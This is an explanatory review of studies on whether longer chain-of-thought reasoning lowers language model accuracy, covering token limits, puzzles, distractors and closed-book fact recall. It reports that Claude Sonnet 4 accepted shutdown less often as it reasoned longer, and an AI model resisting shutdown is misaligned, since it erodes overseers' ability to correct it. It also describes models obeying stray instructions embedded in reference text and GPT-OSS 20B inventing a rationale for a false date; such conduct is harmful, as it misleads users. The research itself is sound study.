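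A model can score lower when its reasoning is cut off partway than when it writes no reasoning. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens four models used without a limit, then capped them at 10% to 70% of that number. With the cap at 50%, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with step-by-step reasoning and 53% when told to give only the answer. With the cap at 10%, Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% and 67%, respectively. The reported scores are consistent with a set of only 30 competition problems, in which case each problem is worth more than three percentage points.

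Missing answers would explain the scores more simply than Su and colleagues' suggestion that incomplete reasoning misleads a model. At the 10% limit, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored at or near zero when they reasoned, as they would if hardly any response reached an answer. Grok 4.1, however, scored 83% at the same limit, and Su and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps the limit did not count all of Grok's reasoning. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the related Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 9,361 tokens per AIME problem, while most of the other commercial models averaged about 2,000.

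### A deficit that remains when the limit is lifted

In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic operations, such as sorting a list or finding its average. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 78.9% using an average of 379 tokens, while its reasoning version, Phi-4-reasoning, scored 72.2% using 6,066. A limit of 1,024 tokens lowered the reasoning model's score to 53.5%.

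Truncation explains the fall from 72.2% to 53.5%, but probably not the original gap of 6.7 points. The researchers read about 5,000 responses from reasoning and standard models and found that fewer than 2% of the traces failed to stop. Answer format doesn't explain much either, since Phi-4 followed instructions in 97.5% of cases and Phi-4-reasoning in 96.2%. In one published example, the reasoning model used 3,214 tokens on a multiplication and made an arithmetic error. The gap looks like a real loss on simple arithmetic, although comparing sibling models cannot show that the reasoning trace caused it.

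In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 55.2% in the main comparison but 92% to 93% in a separate test of different thinking budgets. It followed instructions in just 63.5% of cases in the main comparison, so its low score there probably reflects missing or wrongly formatted answers more than an inability to do arithmetic.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of multiple-choice questions about it. One set, HiToM, uses short stories in which several people enter a room and take turns moving an object and leaving. The simplest questions (order 0) ask where the object is. Order 1 questions ask where a character thinks it is, and order 4 questions nest four beliefs inside one another. ToMATO uses conversations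 and goes up to order 2, while ToMBench covers a wide range of simpler situations.

The table gives the share of correct answers, with the non-reasoning score first in each cell.

| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 0.694 / 0.549 | 0.782 / 0.749 | 0.763 / 0.801 |
| Qwen3-8B, off / on | 0.558 / 0.481 | 0.705 / 0.648 | 0.674 / 0.729 |
| Qwen3-32B, off / on | 0.586 / 0.680 | 0.732 / 0.714 | 0.754 / 0.775 |
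| GPT-4o / o3 | 0.607 / 0.747 | 0.822 / 0.817 | 0.797 / 0.818 |
| GPT-4o / o4-mini | 0.607 / 0.547 | 0.822 / 0.792 | 0.797 / 0.803 |

Reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts in every comparison on ToMBench, did worse in every one on ToMATO, and had mixed results on HiToM. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation damages social reasoning on hard questions, citing three results from HiToM. R1's wrong answers were mostly long ones. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest effort setting and 0.693 at its highest. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.481 to 0.706 when the researchers made it stop thinking after 1,500 tokens.

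Truncation could account for much of this, though that is an inference from Gong and colleagues' settings, and they do not raise the possibility. They capped output at 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. At four to five characters per token, typical of English prose, that is about 8,200 to 10,200 characters. R1's errors form a large peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Responses that hit a limit would all end at about the same length, whereas errors should be spread over many lengths if long reasoning simply confused the model.

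The scores by order are also consistent with a token-limit effect. R1 scored higher than V3 at orders 0 and 1, but its score then fell from 0.508 at order 2 to 0.196 at order 4, while V3's stayed at about 0.6. R1's long wrong answers were concentrated in the higher orders, where a model has more beliefs to track and is more likely to reach the token limit.

The forced-stop experiment shortened the reasoning, but it also left room for an answer. When a trace reached the chosen length, the researchers inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model had to answer. Qwen3-8B then had more than 500 tokens to give an answer it might otherwise never have reached. Stopping the trace when the model was about to write "wait" for the third time has the same problem. That intervention raised the score of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on R1's output, from 0.571 to 0.701.

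Shorter written reasoning helped on these same questions. When Gong and colleagues asked V3 to think step by step, its score rose from 0.665 to 0.723, so written steps evidently don't harm theory of mind in themselves. However, the starting score differs from the 0.694 in the main results, and Qwen3-32B shows a similar discrepancy of 6 points, so small differences in this study deserve little weight.

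Truncation would not explain everything, however. It could explain o3's decline only if the 2,048-token cap applied to that model's hidden reasoning, and Gong and colleagues do not specify which models had an adjustable limit. If o3 ran without the cap, its 14.5-point loss is good evidence that more reasoning hurt. The results on ToMATO are also harder to attribute to the limit. R1's errors there were less concentrated in long outputs, and changing the effort setting made almost no difference. Stopping Qwen3-32B's reasoning at 1,000 tokens left it room to answer but raised its score only from 0.714 to 0.728, no better than the 0.732 it achieved with thinking off.

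Gong and colleagues also read wrong answers and found substantive errors, such as updating a character's belief after that character had left the room, but they give no counts. Rerunning the test with a higher limit, say 16,000 tokens, would show whether the token limit or faulty reasoning explains the deficit. The researchers only shortened the traces and report no run with a higher limit.

### Answer options

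Gong and colleagues then removed the answer options from HiToM, so the models had to name the location themselves. R1's score rose from 0.549 to 0.691. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.481 to 0.629 with thinking on, but fell from 0.557 to 0.510 with thinking off. Changing only the format therefore turned Qwen3-8B's 8-point deficit with thinking on into a 12-point advantage.

The researchers believe that answer options lead a reasoning model to take a shortcut. In the traces they examined, the model tried to justify one option or another instead of following the story to its conclusion. To prevent this, they had models reason without seeing the options and then choose from the list. This method also improved scores on HiToM, but not on the other two tests. Their questions are more open, such as why one child smiles at another, and a model that reasons without the options may reach a plausible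 answer that is not on the list.

The token limit may have contributed here too. A HiToM question in the paper lists 15 options. Aggarwal and colleagues found, on other questions, that each irrelevant option lengthened a trace by about 42 tokens. At that rate, 14 wrong options would add almost 600 tokens, more than a quarter of the 2,048 available. Removing them would let more traces finish even if the model reasoned the same way. The drop for Qwen3-8B with thinking off needs a different explanation, since its direct answers were unlikely to reach the limit. Options probably help a model that answers immediately because they narrow the choice.

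In formal subjects, however, answer options may help reasoning models. Gong and colleagues, citing *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2025) by Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, say that multiple choice often improves performance there because the options narrow the possible answers and give the model something to check its work against. A multiple-choice score can therefore understate a reasoning model's ability in one subject and overstate it in another.

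### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute over token limits began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. They chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase in small steps.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 moves |
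| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river; no actor may be near another's agent unless their own is present | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in proportion to N |

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and between R1 and V3. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per response. A program checked each move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Solutions did not have to be the shortest possible.

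Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes. On the simplest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. At medium complexity, the reasoning models did better. At high complexity, both scored zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models wrote longer traces as puzzles got harder, but shorter ones close to the point of collapse, although most were far below the token limit. Performance did not improve when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. They concluded that the models have trouble carrying out exact steps, not just finding a solution.

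The collapse shows a limit on what reasoning can achieve, but it does not show reasoning doing worse than a direct answer, since both kinds of model failed and the reasoning models solved harder puzzles before failing. Only the results on the simplest puzzles show reasoning doing worse.

#### The objections

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the reported failures of reasoning came from practical constraints in the experiments. The comment credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its clearest objection concerns River Crossing. The original study used a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles, but no more than five pairs can get across with three seats. From six pairs upward, the models scored zero on puzzles that have no solution.

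Lawsen also objected to the length of the required answers. A list of moves for Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens per move. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. Some models wrote that they were shortening the list "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

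Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all T tokens right with probability p^T. With p = 0.9999 and 10,000 tokens, the chance of a perfect answer is only 37%. Finally, Lawsen pointed out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the checking program accepted any valid one, and that the shortest can be far harder to find.

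Token limits do not explain why most models collapse on Tower of Hanoi. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens, and even 12 disks need only about 41,000. Lawsen first assumed that models write out the full list of moves again at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that most models collapse well before they run out of tokens, and argues that they choose to stop early. The program test is not decisive either, because Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise. Writing the standard program shows that a model can reproduce the method, but the Apple study tested whether it could carry the method out.

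#### The reply and a rerun

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The main results remained. Most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, the first illegal move typically came about 100 moves into a 1,023-move solution, long before the answer could have reached the token limit.

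The researchers also reran R1 at temperature 0 to test whether random sampling had caused the errors. The collapse persisted, and R1 failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with normal sampling. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not the accumulation of errors over a long answer, since a model can make mistakes at temperature 0 too. A constant error rate does not fit the results perfectly either, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12.

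Because models may already have known the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, the revised paper also gave them one for Checker Jumping and again found no improvement. This test is weaker than the Tower of Hanoi test because the model still has to search for the solution. With the Checker Jumping algorithm, it has to try every possible move and go back when it gets stuck, whereas the Tower of Hanoi algorithm generates the correct moves directly.

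Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10 times per setting. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. This kept each answer short, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

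This is the best evidence that output length did not cause the collapse. Accumulated errors could still explain it, because one bad move ruined the trial. To finish 255 moves without a mistake half the time, a model must get each move right about 99.7% of the time. A model that is good at the puzzle could still fall short of that.

On River Crossing, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat had four seats. This is weak evidence against the original result because the puzzle is easy with four seats. Two pairs row over, one pair rows back, and partners always stay together. This pattern gets 100 pairs across in 197 trips. With three seats, two pairs cannot travel together, and Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs despite using more tokens. The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had argued, but Gemini still struggled on small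 puzzles that do have a solution.

The debate over impossible puzzles and long answers did not cover the easiest puzzles, where the reasoning models Apple tested sometimes did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. Token limits cannot explain those results. Shojaee and colleagues examined Claude's reasoning traces for these puzzles and found that the model often reached the correct solution early, then went on to explore wrong ones.

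## Can thinking longer turn a right answer into a wrong one?

More reasoning could lower accuracy, even with a generous token limit, if a model finds the right solution and then moves away from it, as Claude did on Apple's easiest puzzles. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" when performance falls as test-time compute increases. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tasks to look for this effect and tested nine reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open-weights models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and R1.

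The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the first, the prompt gave the model a budget of thinking tokens and told it that it must use all of them. For a budget of zero, the researchers turned thinking off. OpenAI's models don't accept such budgets, so the researchers ran them at low, medium and high effort instead. In the second, the prompt gave no budget. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers sorted the five answers by length. They then compared the accuracy of all the shortest answers, all the second-shortest, and so on.

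### Counting with distractions

The simplest task gives a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Gema and colleagues inserted one to five distractors between the statement and the question. The distractors were either mathematical, such as statements about probabilities, or snippets of Python code. They wrote 2,500 questions of each kind.

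With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time when it reasoned little or not at all. Its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its traces grew, both when researchers assigned it reasoning budgets and when they sorted its answers by length. With Python distractors and assigned budgets, it fell to about 80%. R1 had the largest decline, from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractors, but only when researchers sorted its answers by length, not when they assigned it larger budgets. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect on the mathematical version, perhaps partly because it wrote shorter traces. On the Python version, o3 improved with more effort but still scored lower than Opus 4 did even after declining.

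In the traces that Gema and colleagues read, a model typically discussed the distractors first, then the simple answer, then the distractors again. Its reasoning seemed aimed at using every piece of information in the prompt, which often works well because most exam questions contain few irrelevant details.

The subject of the distractors mattered. Remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or what other AI models would answer lowered accuracy by two points at most. To lower it more, a distractor apparently has to look like part of a problem that the model could work on.

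A variant of the task disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. One question describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (the answer is 1). Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate on these questions with larger reasoning budgets, and they often named the paradox at the start of their traces. Adding irrelevant sentences raised accuracy, most of all for o3. Gema and colleagues believe that the extra sentences made the paradox harder to recognise, so the models were less likely to apply a remembered solution. They could not check this in o3's traces because OpenAI hides them. Their explanation is consistent with evidence cited by Hu and colleagues that the length of a trace often depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how hard it is.

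Longer reasoning did not generally lower accuracy on existing tests. Gema and colleagues found no decline when they ran Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on four sets of school arithmetic problems, including GSM8K and a version of it with irrelevant sentences added. On nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, more reasoning mostly improved scores or left them unchanged. However, the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens per arithmetic problem, fewer than on the counting questions, so the arithmetic results do not show how a very long trace would affect accuracy on an easy sum.

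### Predicting grades and solving zebra puzzles

In another task, the models predicted the grades of 500 students from a public dataset, on a scale from 0 to 10, using details such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Study time correlated most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73. When Opus 4 answered directly, its predictions depended mainly on study time. With larger reasoning budgets, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse.

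When the prompt included the details and grades of 8 or 16 other students, every model predicted more accurately, and longer reasoning stopped reducing accuracy in all models except o3-mini. In their traces, the models looked for the most similar students and used their grades as a guide. Without examples, a model has nothing to check its theories against, and it can produce more of them in a longer trace.

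In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out, for example, which person lives in which house and has which job. Gema and colleagues used 200 of these puzzles, with grids from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8. They estimate that the largest puzzles need about 6,400 tokens if the model makes no wrong turns, well below the limit of 16,000, so running out of tokens probably doesn't explain the failures. In the longest traces, models often tested one hypothesis after another and doubted deductions they had already made.

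The table shows how many of the nine models got worse or better with longer reasoning, based on the study's own summary of its results. The rest had flat or unclear trends.

| Task | Larger budget or higher effort | Longer answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | 3 worse, 3 better | 7 worse, 0 better |
| Counting, Python distractors | 3 worse, 3 better | 2 worse, 0 better |
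| Grade prediction without examples | 4 worse, 1 better | 2 worse, 0 better |
| Zebra puzzles | 0 worse, 4 better | 9 worse, 0 better |

On zebra puzzles, all nine models did worse in their longer answers. But when Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning, four models did better and none did clearly worse.

### Does the length cause the errors?

Ranking a model's answers to each question by length shows that longer answers are more often wrong, but not that length caused the errors. Hard questions aren't overrepresented among the long answers, because each question contributes one answer to every rank. However, the model may reason well in one attempt at a question and badly in another. If it misreads a clue early on, that mistake could lead both to a wrong answer and to a longer one, as the model tries to resolve the contradictions.

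An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model gets confused in 20% of its attempts. When it is confused, it writes 2,000 tokens and is always wrong. Otherwise it writes 500 tokens and is always right. Confusion causes both the extra length and the errors, so length itself has no effect on accuracy. Take five attempts at each question and sort them by length. The longest is right only if none of the five was confused, which happens 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The shortest is wrong only if all five were confused, which almost never happens.

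| | Shortest | Second | Third | Fourth | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 99% | 94% | 74% | 33% |

This fall is steeper than R1's, but length caused none of it. If a researcher made every attempt either 500 or 2,000 tokens long without changing how often the model got confused, accuracy would be 80% in both cases.

Several other studies report the same kind of correlation. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared answers to the same question, leaving out traces that never finished. On mathematics, choosing the shortest trace instead of a random one raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 points, depending on the model. Across all its benchmarks, choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points. On one easy programming problem in *SEER* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 averaged 2,037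 tokens when it failed and 850 when it succeeded. Picking the shortest of several answers can help even if shortness is only a sign that an attempt went smoothly. But these results give no reason to expect that cutting a long attempt short would have made it correct.

Assigning a budget comes closer to an experiment, because the researcher sets a target for the reasoning length before the model has had a chance to get confused. The models followed the budgets only loosely, which probably makes any real effect look smaller. A more serious problem is that changing the budget also changes the prompt. A model that must use thousands of tokens on a question about two pieces of fruit needs something to write about, and the distractors are the only other material in the prompt. The instruction to use so many tokens may therefore cause part of the decline.

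Gema and colleagues tested whether the harm came from pressure to fill the reasoning budget. They gave the models a budget but told them they need not use all of it. All three Claude models still got worse with longer reasoning on the counting questions with mathematical distractors. With Python distractors, Opus 4's accuracy fell less than it had under the earlier prompt, and Sonnet 3.7's was stable. The pressure to fill the budget seems to explain only part of the harm.

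Several results therefore hold up despite the objection about confusion: the Claude models' losses on the counting questions, those of Opus 4 and R1 on the disguised paradoxes, and those of four models on grade prediction. R1's fall from 70% to 30% does not count as evidence that length causes errors, and neither do the declines on zebra puzzles. The study's summary and appendix call R1's trend on those puzzles flat or noisy, although its main discussion says R1 gets clearly worse with larger budgets.

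Gema and colleagues also ran safety tasks, including one that asked models, under assigned reasoning budgets, how they would feel about being shut down. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of its answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71% to 72% for R1. Sonnet 4 was the only model with a consistent decline, and in its longer traces it often questioned whether the preference it had described was real. The shutdown questions were multiple choice, so they measure what a model writes about shutdown rather than what it would do. Most of the other 14 safety tasks produced flat or unclear trends.

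### Errors that build up over many steps

One explanation for inverse scaling is that every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. *When More Is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy typically rises as a model takes more steps, reaches a peak and then falls. In its theory of overthinking, the best length of reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model.

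A simple formula illustrates the idea, though it is not the one in the paper. Suppose that a model splits a problem into N equal steps. Smaller steps are easier, so the chance of getting one wrong because it is too big is (d/N)², where d measures how hard the problem is for this model. There is also a fixed chance s of a slip at every step, however small. If one mistake ruins the answer, then

accuracy = [(1 − s) × (1 − (d/N)²)]^N

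With d = 1 and s = 0.01, the model is right 68% of the time with 3 steps, 82% with 10, 59% with 50 and 36% with 100. When errors are rare, the best number of steps is about d/√s, which is 10 in this case. It rises to about 20 for a problem twice as hard, and falls to about 5 for a model that finds the original problem half as hard. The theory therefore predicts that the best number of steps increases with the problem's difficulty and decreases with the model's ability.

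Experiments support both predictions. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the best length for Qwen2.5-7B rose steadily from GSM8K through the five difficulty levels of the MATH competition problems, and more powerful models settled on shorter reasoning. But that study attributes the pattern to overfitting, or learning the training examples too closely, so the pattern alone can't settle which theory is right. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts that larger and more capable models need less reasoning. The hardest AIME competition problems it tested had no clear best length, although accuracy could still fall as reasoning got longer.

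The argument's weak point is its assumption that mistakes are permanent. Reasoning models often correct themselves, as Nyandwi and colleagues found on MATH-500. Suppose that each further round of checking makes a right answer wrong with probability a and a wrong answer right with probability b. After many rounds, accuracy settles at b/(a + b) rather than falling to zero. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, accuracy moves toward 75%, falling if the model starts at 99% and rising if it starts at 50%.

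This would explain why researchers mostly find harm on questions that a model can already answer. It does not explain why Gema and colleagues found harm on some easy questions and not others. Sonnet 4 was highly accurate on both school arithmetic and the counting questions, but lost accuracy only on the counting questions. Its reasoning traces were shorter on arithmetic, which may account for part of the difference. The rest probably depends on what the prompt gives the model to think about, which a formula based only on the number of steps does not include.

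### Answers that spread out

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, propose that longer thinking makes a model's answers more varied. They imagine answers as points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with centre μ₁ and variance v₁, where variance measures how widely they spread. The reward for an answer is another bell curve, centred on the correct answer μ₂, with variance v₂. The average reward is then

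1/√(2π(v₁ + v₂)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(v₁ + v₂)))

Suppose the model's typical answer is 2 units away from the correct one and v₂ is 1. If the model always gives its typical answer, so that v₁ is 0, the average reward is 0.054. When v₁ rises to 3, more answers land near the correct one and the average reward rises to 0.121. When v₁ reaches 24, the answers are so scattered that the average reward falls to 0.074. The average reward is highest when v₁ + v₂ equals the squared distance between the typical answer and the correct one, which is 4 here. If the typical answer is already correct, any increase in variance lowers the average reward.

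Ghosal and colleagues tested this by making three small models distilled from R1 keep thinking. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its trace, they replaced it with "Wait". On GSM8K, the accuracy of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. With more insertions, accuracy fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other two models and on harder mathematics.

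This is better causal evidence than sorting answers by length, because the researchers decided when the model should continue. But "Wait" is an unnatural prompt that suggests something is wrong with the answer, and a model that receives this hint repeatedly may change a correct answer for that reason. Some traces may also have reached the models' limit of 32,000 tokens. The experiment shows that forcing a small model to reconsider can make its answers worse, but not that this happens when a model decides how long to think. However, *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites earlier work that found cases in which R1, without such prompting, reached the correct answer but then abandoned it and followed a longer, wrong path.

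Ghosal and colleagues also measured the entropy of the model's responses, which is zero when every response is the same and rises as they become more varied. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew to 6,136 tokens. The increase fits the theory, but it is surprisingly large. The model still answered more than 70% of the questions correctly, so if the measure covered only final answers, the wrong ones would have to be spread over at least 80 equally likely values per question to reach an average of 2.79. The measure probably also includes differences in wording.

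If a model's answers scatter around the correct one, as the theory holds, taking the most common answer from many short attempts should work better than extending a single attempt. With a budget of 16,000 tokens on GSM8K, voting among short traces raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over normal thinking, while repeatedly inserting "Wait" to extend a single attempt lowered it by 11.8 points. But voting usually helps whether or not a model overthinks. A more direct test of the theory would be to vote among the long traces. If long thinking only adds scatter, the correct answer should still be the most common.

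With a larger reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4 systematically based its grade predictions less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which scatter alone cannot explain. In the formula's terms, the centre of its answers moved, and voting does not correct an error that most attempts share. The mathematical distractors may likewise draw the model towards a particular wrong calculation. If so, sampling more answers would help with the problem Ghosal and colleagues describe but not with the grade predictions or the distractors, for which better information in the prompt is more promising.

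### Distractors and trick questions in newer models

Developers have since replaced all nine models that Gema and colleagues tested. The closest experiments from 2026 use different questions, and their results are mixed.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 trick questions in 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's overall score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%, but scores fell in some categories. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and Opus 4.6 lost 20 points on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word. Tang concludes that longer deliberation can lead a model to abandon a correct first answer.

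The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Each category has only five questions, and the published totals imply 15 answers per category, so a 20-point loss is three answers, which could all come from a single question. On the same questions about word scope, GPT-5.4 gained 13.3 points with thinking. The overall gains also did not carry over to the Chinese version of the test, where thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 65.7% and Opus 4.6's from 83.3% to 80.0%. The safest reading is that thinking made little difference on these trick questions.

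*DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer deficit. Its 150 prompts are easy for people but designed to provoke needless reasoning, for instance by asking a question that has no answer. R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used up to 70 times more tokens than necessary and often failed on tasks that GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, handled more accurately. The result shows that reasoning models can fail on such prompts, but not that their reasoning traces cause the failure, because GPT-4o is not the non-reasoning counterpart of R1 or Claude.

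*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) made the better-controlled comparison by switching thinking on and off in the same models. Its prompts contain reference text with stray instructions, which the model should treat as part of the text and not obey. Thinking made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters consistently worse at this, and only larger models benefited. The larger models also have a mixture-of-experts design, where the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so size may not fully explain the difference.

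Irrelevant material can greatly lower reasoning models' scores, but that alone does not show that reasoning is the cause. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added unrelated documents, old chat messages or misleading passages to 11 existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 with misleading passages. The most striking figure, a loss of 80.6% for a small model distilled from R1, depends heavily on the use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. This model scored 0.8 on one test, and an ordinary average of the same scores falls by about 45%. All seven models in the main comparison were reasoning models, so it does not show whether non-reasoning models would have lost less. Lee and colleagues also report that accuracy fell as traces got longer, but they sorted answers by length, so some other difference between the short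 and long answers could explain the fall.

Piyush Akimitsu's *Wrong and More Confident* compares models with and without reasoning on a graduate economics exam. Akimitsu added irrelevant passages, typically 37 words long, that left the correct answers unchanged but lowered average accuracy by 12.3 points.

| Models | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with it | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
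| 17 that reason by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 |
| 16 that can reason but did not in this test | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 |
| 5 with no reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 |

The differences between the three losses are not statistically significant, and Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection. That holds when the losses are measured in percentage points, but as a share of their original accuracy, the models that reason by default lost 17% and those with no reasoning mode lost 31%. The comparison is also between different models, rather than the same models with reasoning on and off, so other differences between them could hide a benefit or harm from reasoning.

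Each model answered every version of a problem five times. When the problem included the irrelevant passage, models that reason by default gave different answers across attempts slightly more often, while those with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Taking the most common answer from several attempts might therefore help the reasoning models more, though Akimitsu did not test this.

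The exam also shows that distraction and overthinking are separate problems. With the irrelevant passage, the models that reason by default scored 11 points lower because they reasoned about the wrong things, but they used about as many reasoning tokens as without it.

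## Does more thinking help a model recall facts or admit ignorance?

An arithmetic problem contains everything needed to solve it, but a model can only answer a question about the year a professor won an award if it learned the date in training. If it can't recall the date, the best it can do is decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Extra thinking could help the model recall the date or recognise that it should decline, but it could also lead the model to state something false with confidence, which is known as a hallucination.

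### Longer thinking on closed-book questions

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of closed-book questions, which a model must answer without looking anything up. SimpleQA covers single facts on topics from science to television, FACTS Parametric has questions similar to what people type into search engines, and FRAMES has questions that require combining several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

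To lengthen the thinking, the researchers raised the effort setting for OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini, and the thinking budget for Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For Qwen3 and the models distilled from R1, they inserted "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking. In most prompts, they instructed the model to answer only if it was sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". A grading model marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the tested model answered incorrectly.

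Accuracy mostly stayed flat as models reasoned longer. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three sets. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 20B gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but gained nothing more at high effort. Both Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not improve further at 2,048. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini often could not finish its reasoning at the smallest budgets, so its early gain is partly another effect of token limits.

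Wrong answers often became more common with more reasoning. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate rose by over 15 points as its average reasoning trace grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rate rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for GPT-OSS 20B. At high effort, 95% of GPT-OSS 20B's new hallucinations were on questions it had declined at low effort, and only 5% replaced a correct answer.

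Two models hallucinated less when they thought for longer, mostly because they declined to answer more often rather than because they recalled more facts. Grok-3 mini's hallucination rate fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA and 8.0 on FACTS Parametric, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's fell by over 12 points on SimpleQA as its traces tripled in length. In about nine out of ten cases where a SimpleQA hallucination disappeared, the model had switched to "I don't know". By contrast, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking budget doubled from 256 to 512 tokens on FRAMES, 71.5% of the hallucinations that disappeared became correct answers.

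One pair of traces shows how a model can produce reasons for a guess and then give it as the answer. The question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an AI society. At low effort, GPT-OSS 20B considered 2011 and 2012, then declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested 2005, wrote that his CV might list that year, claimed to recall a list on the society's website, and answered 2005, though the correct year is 1993.

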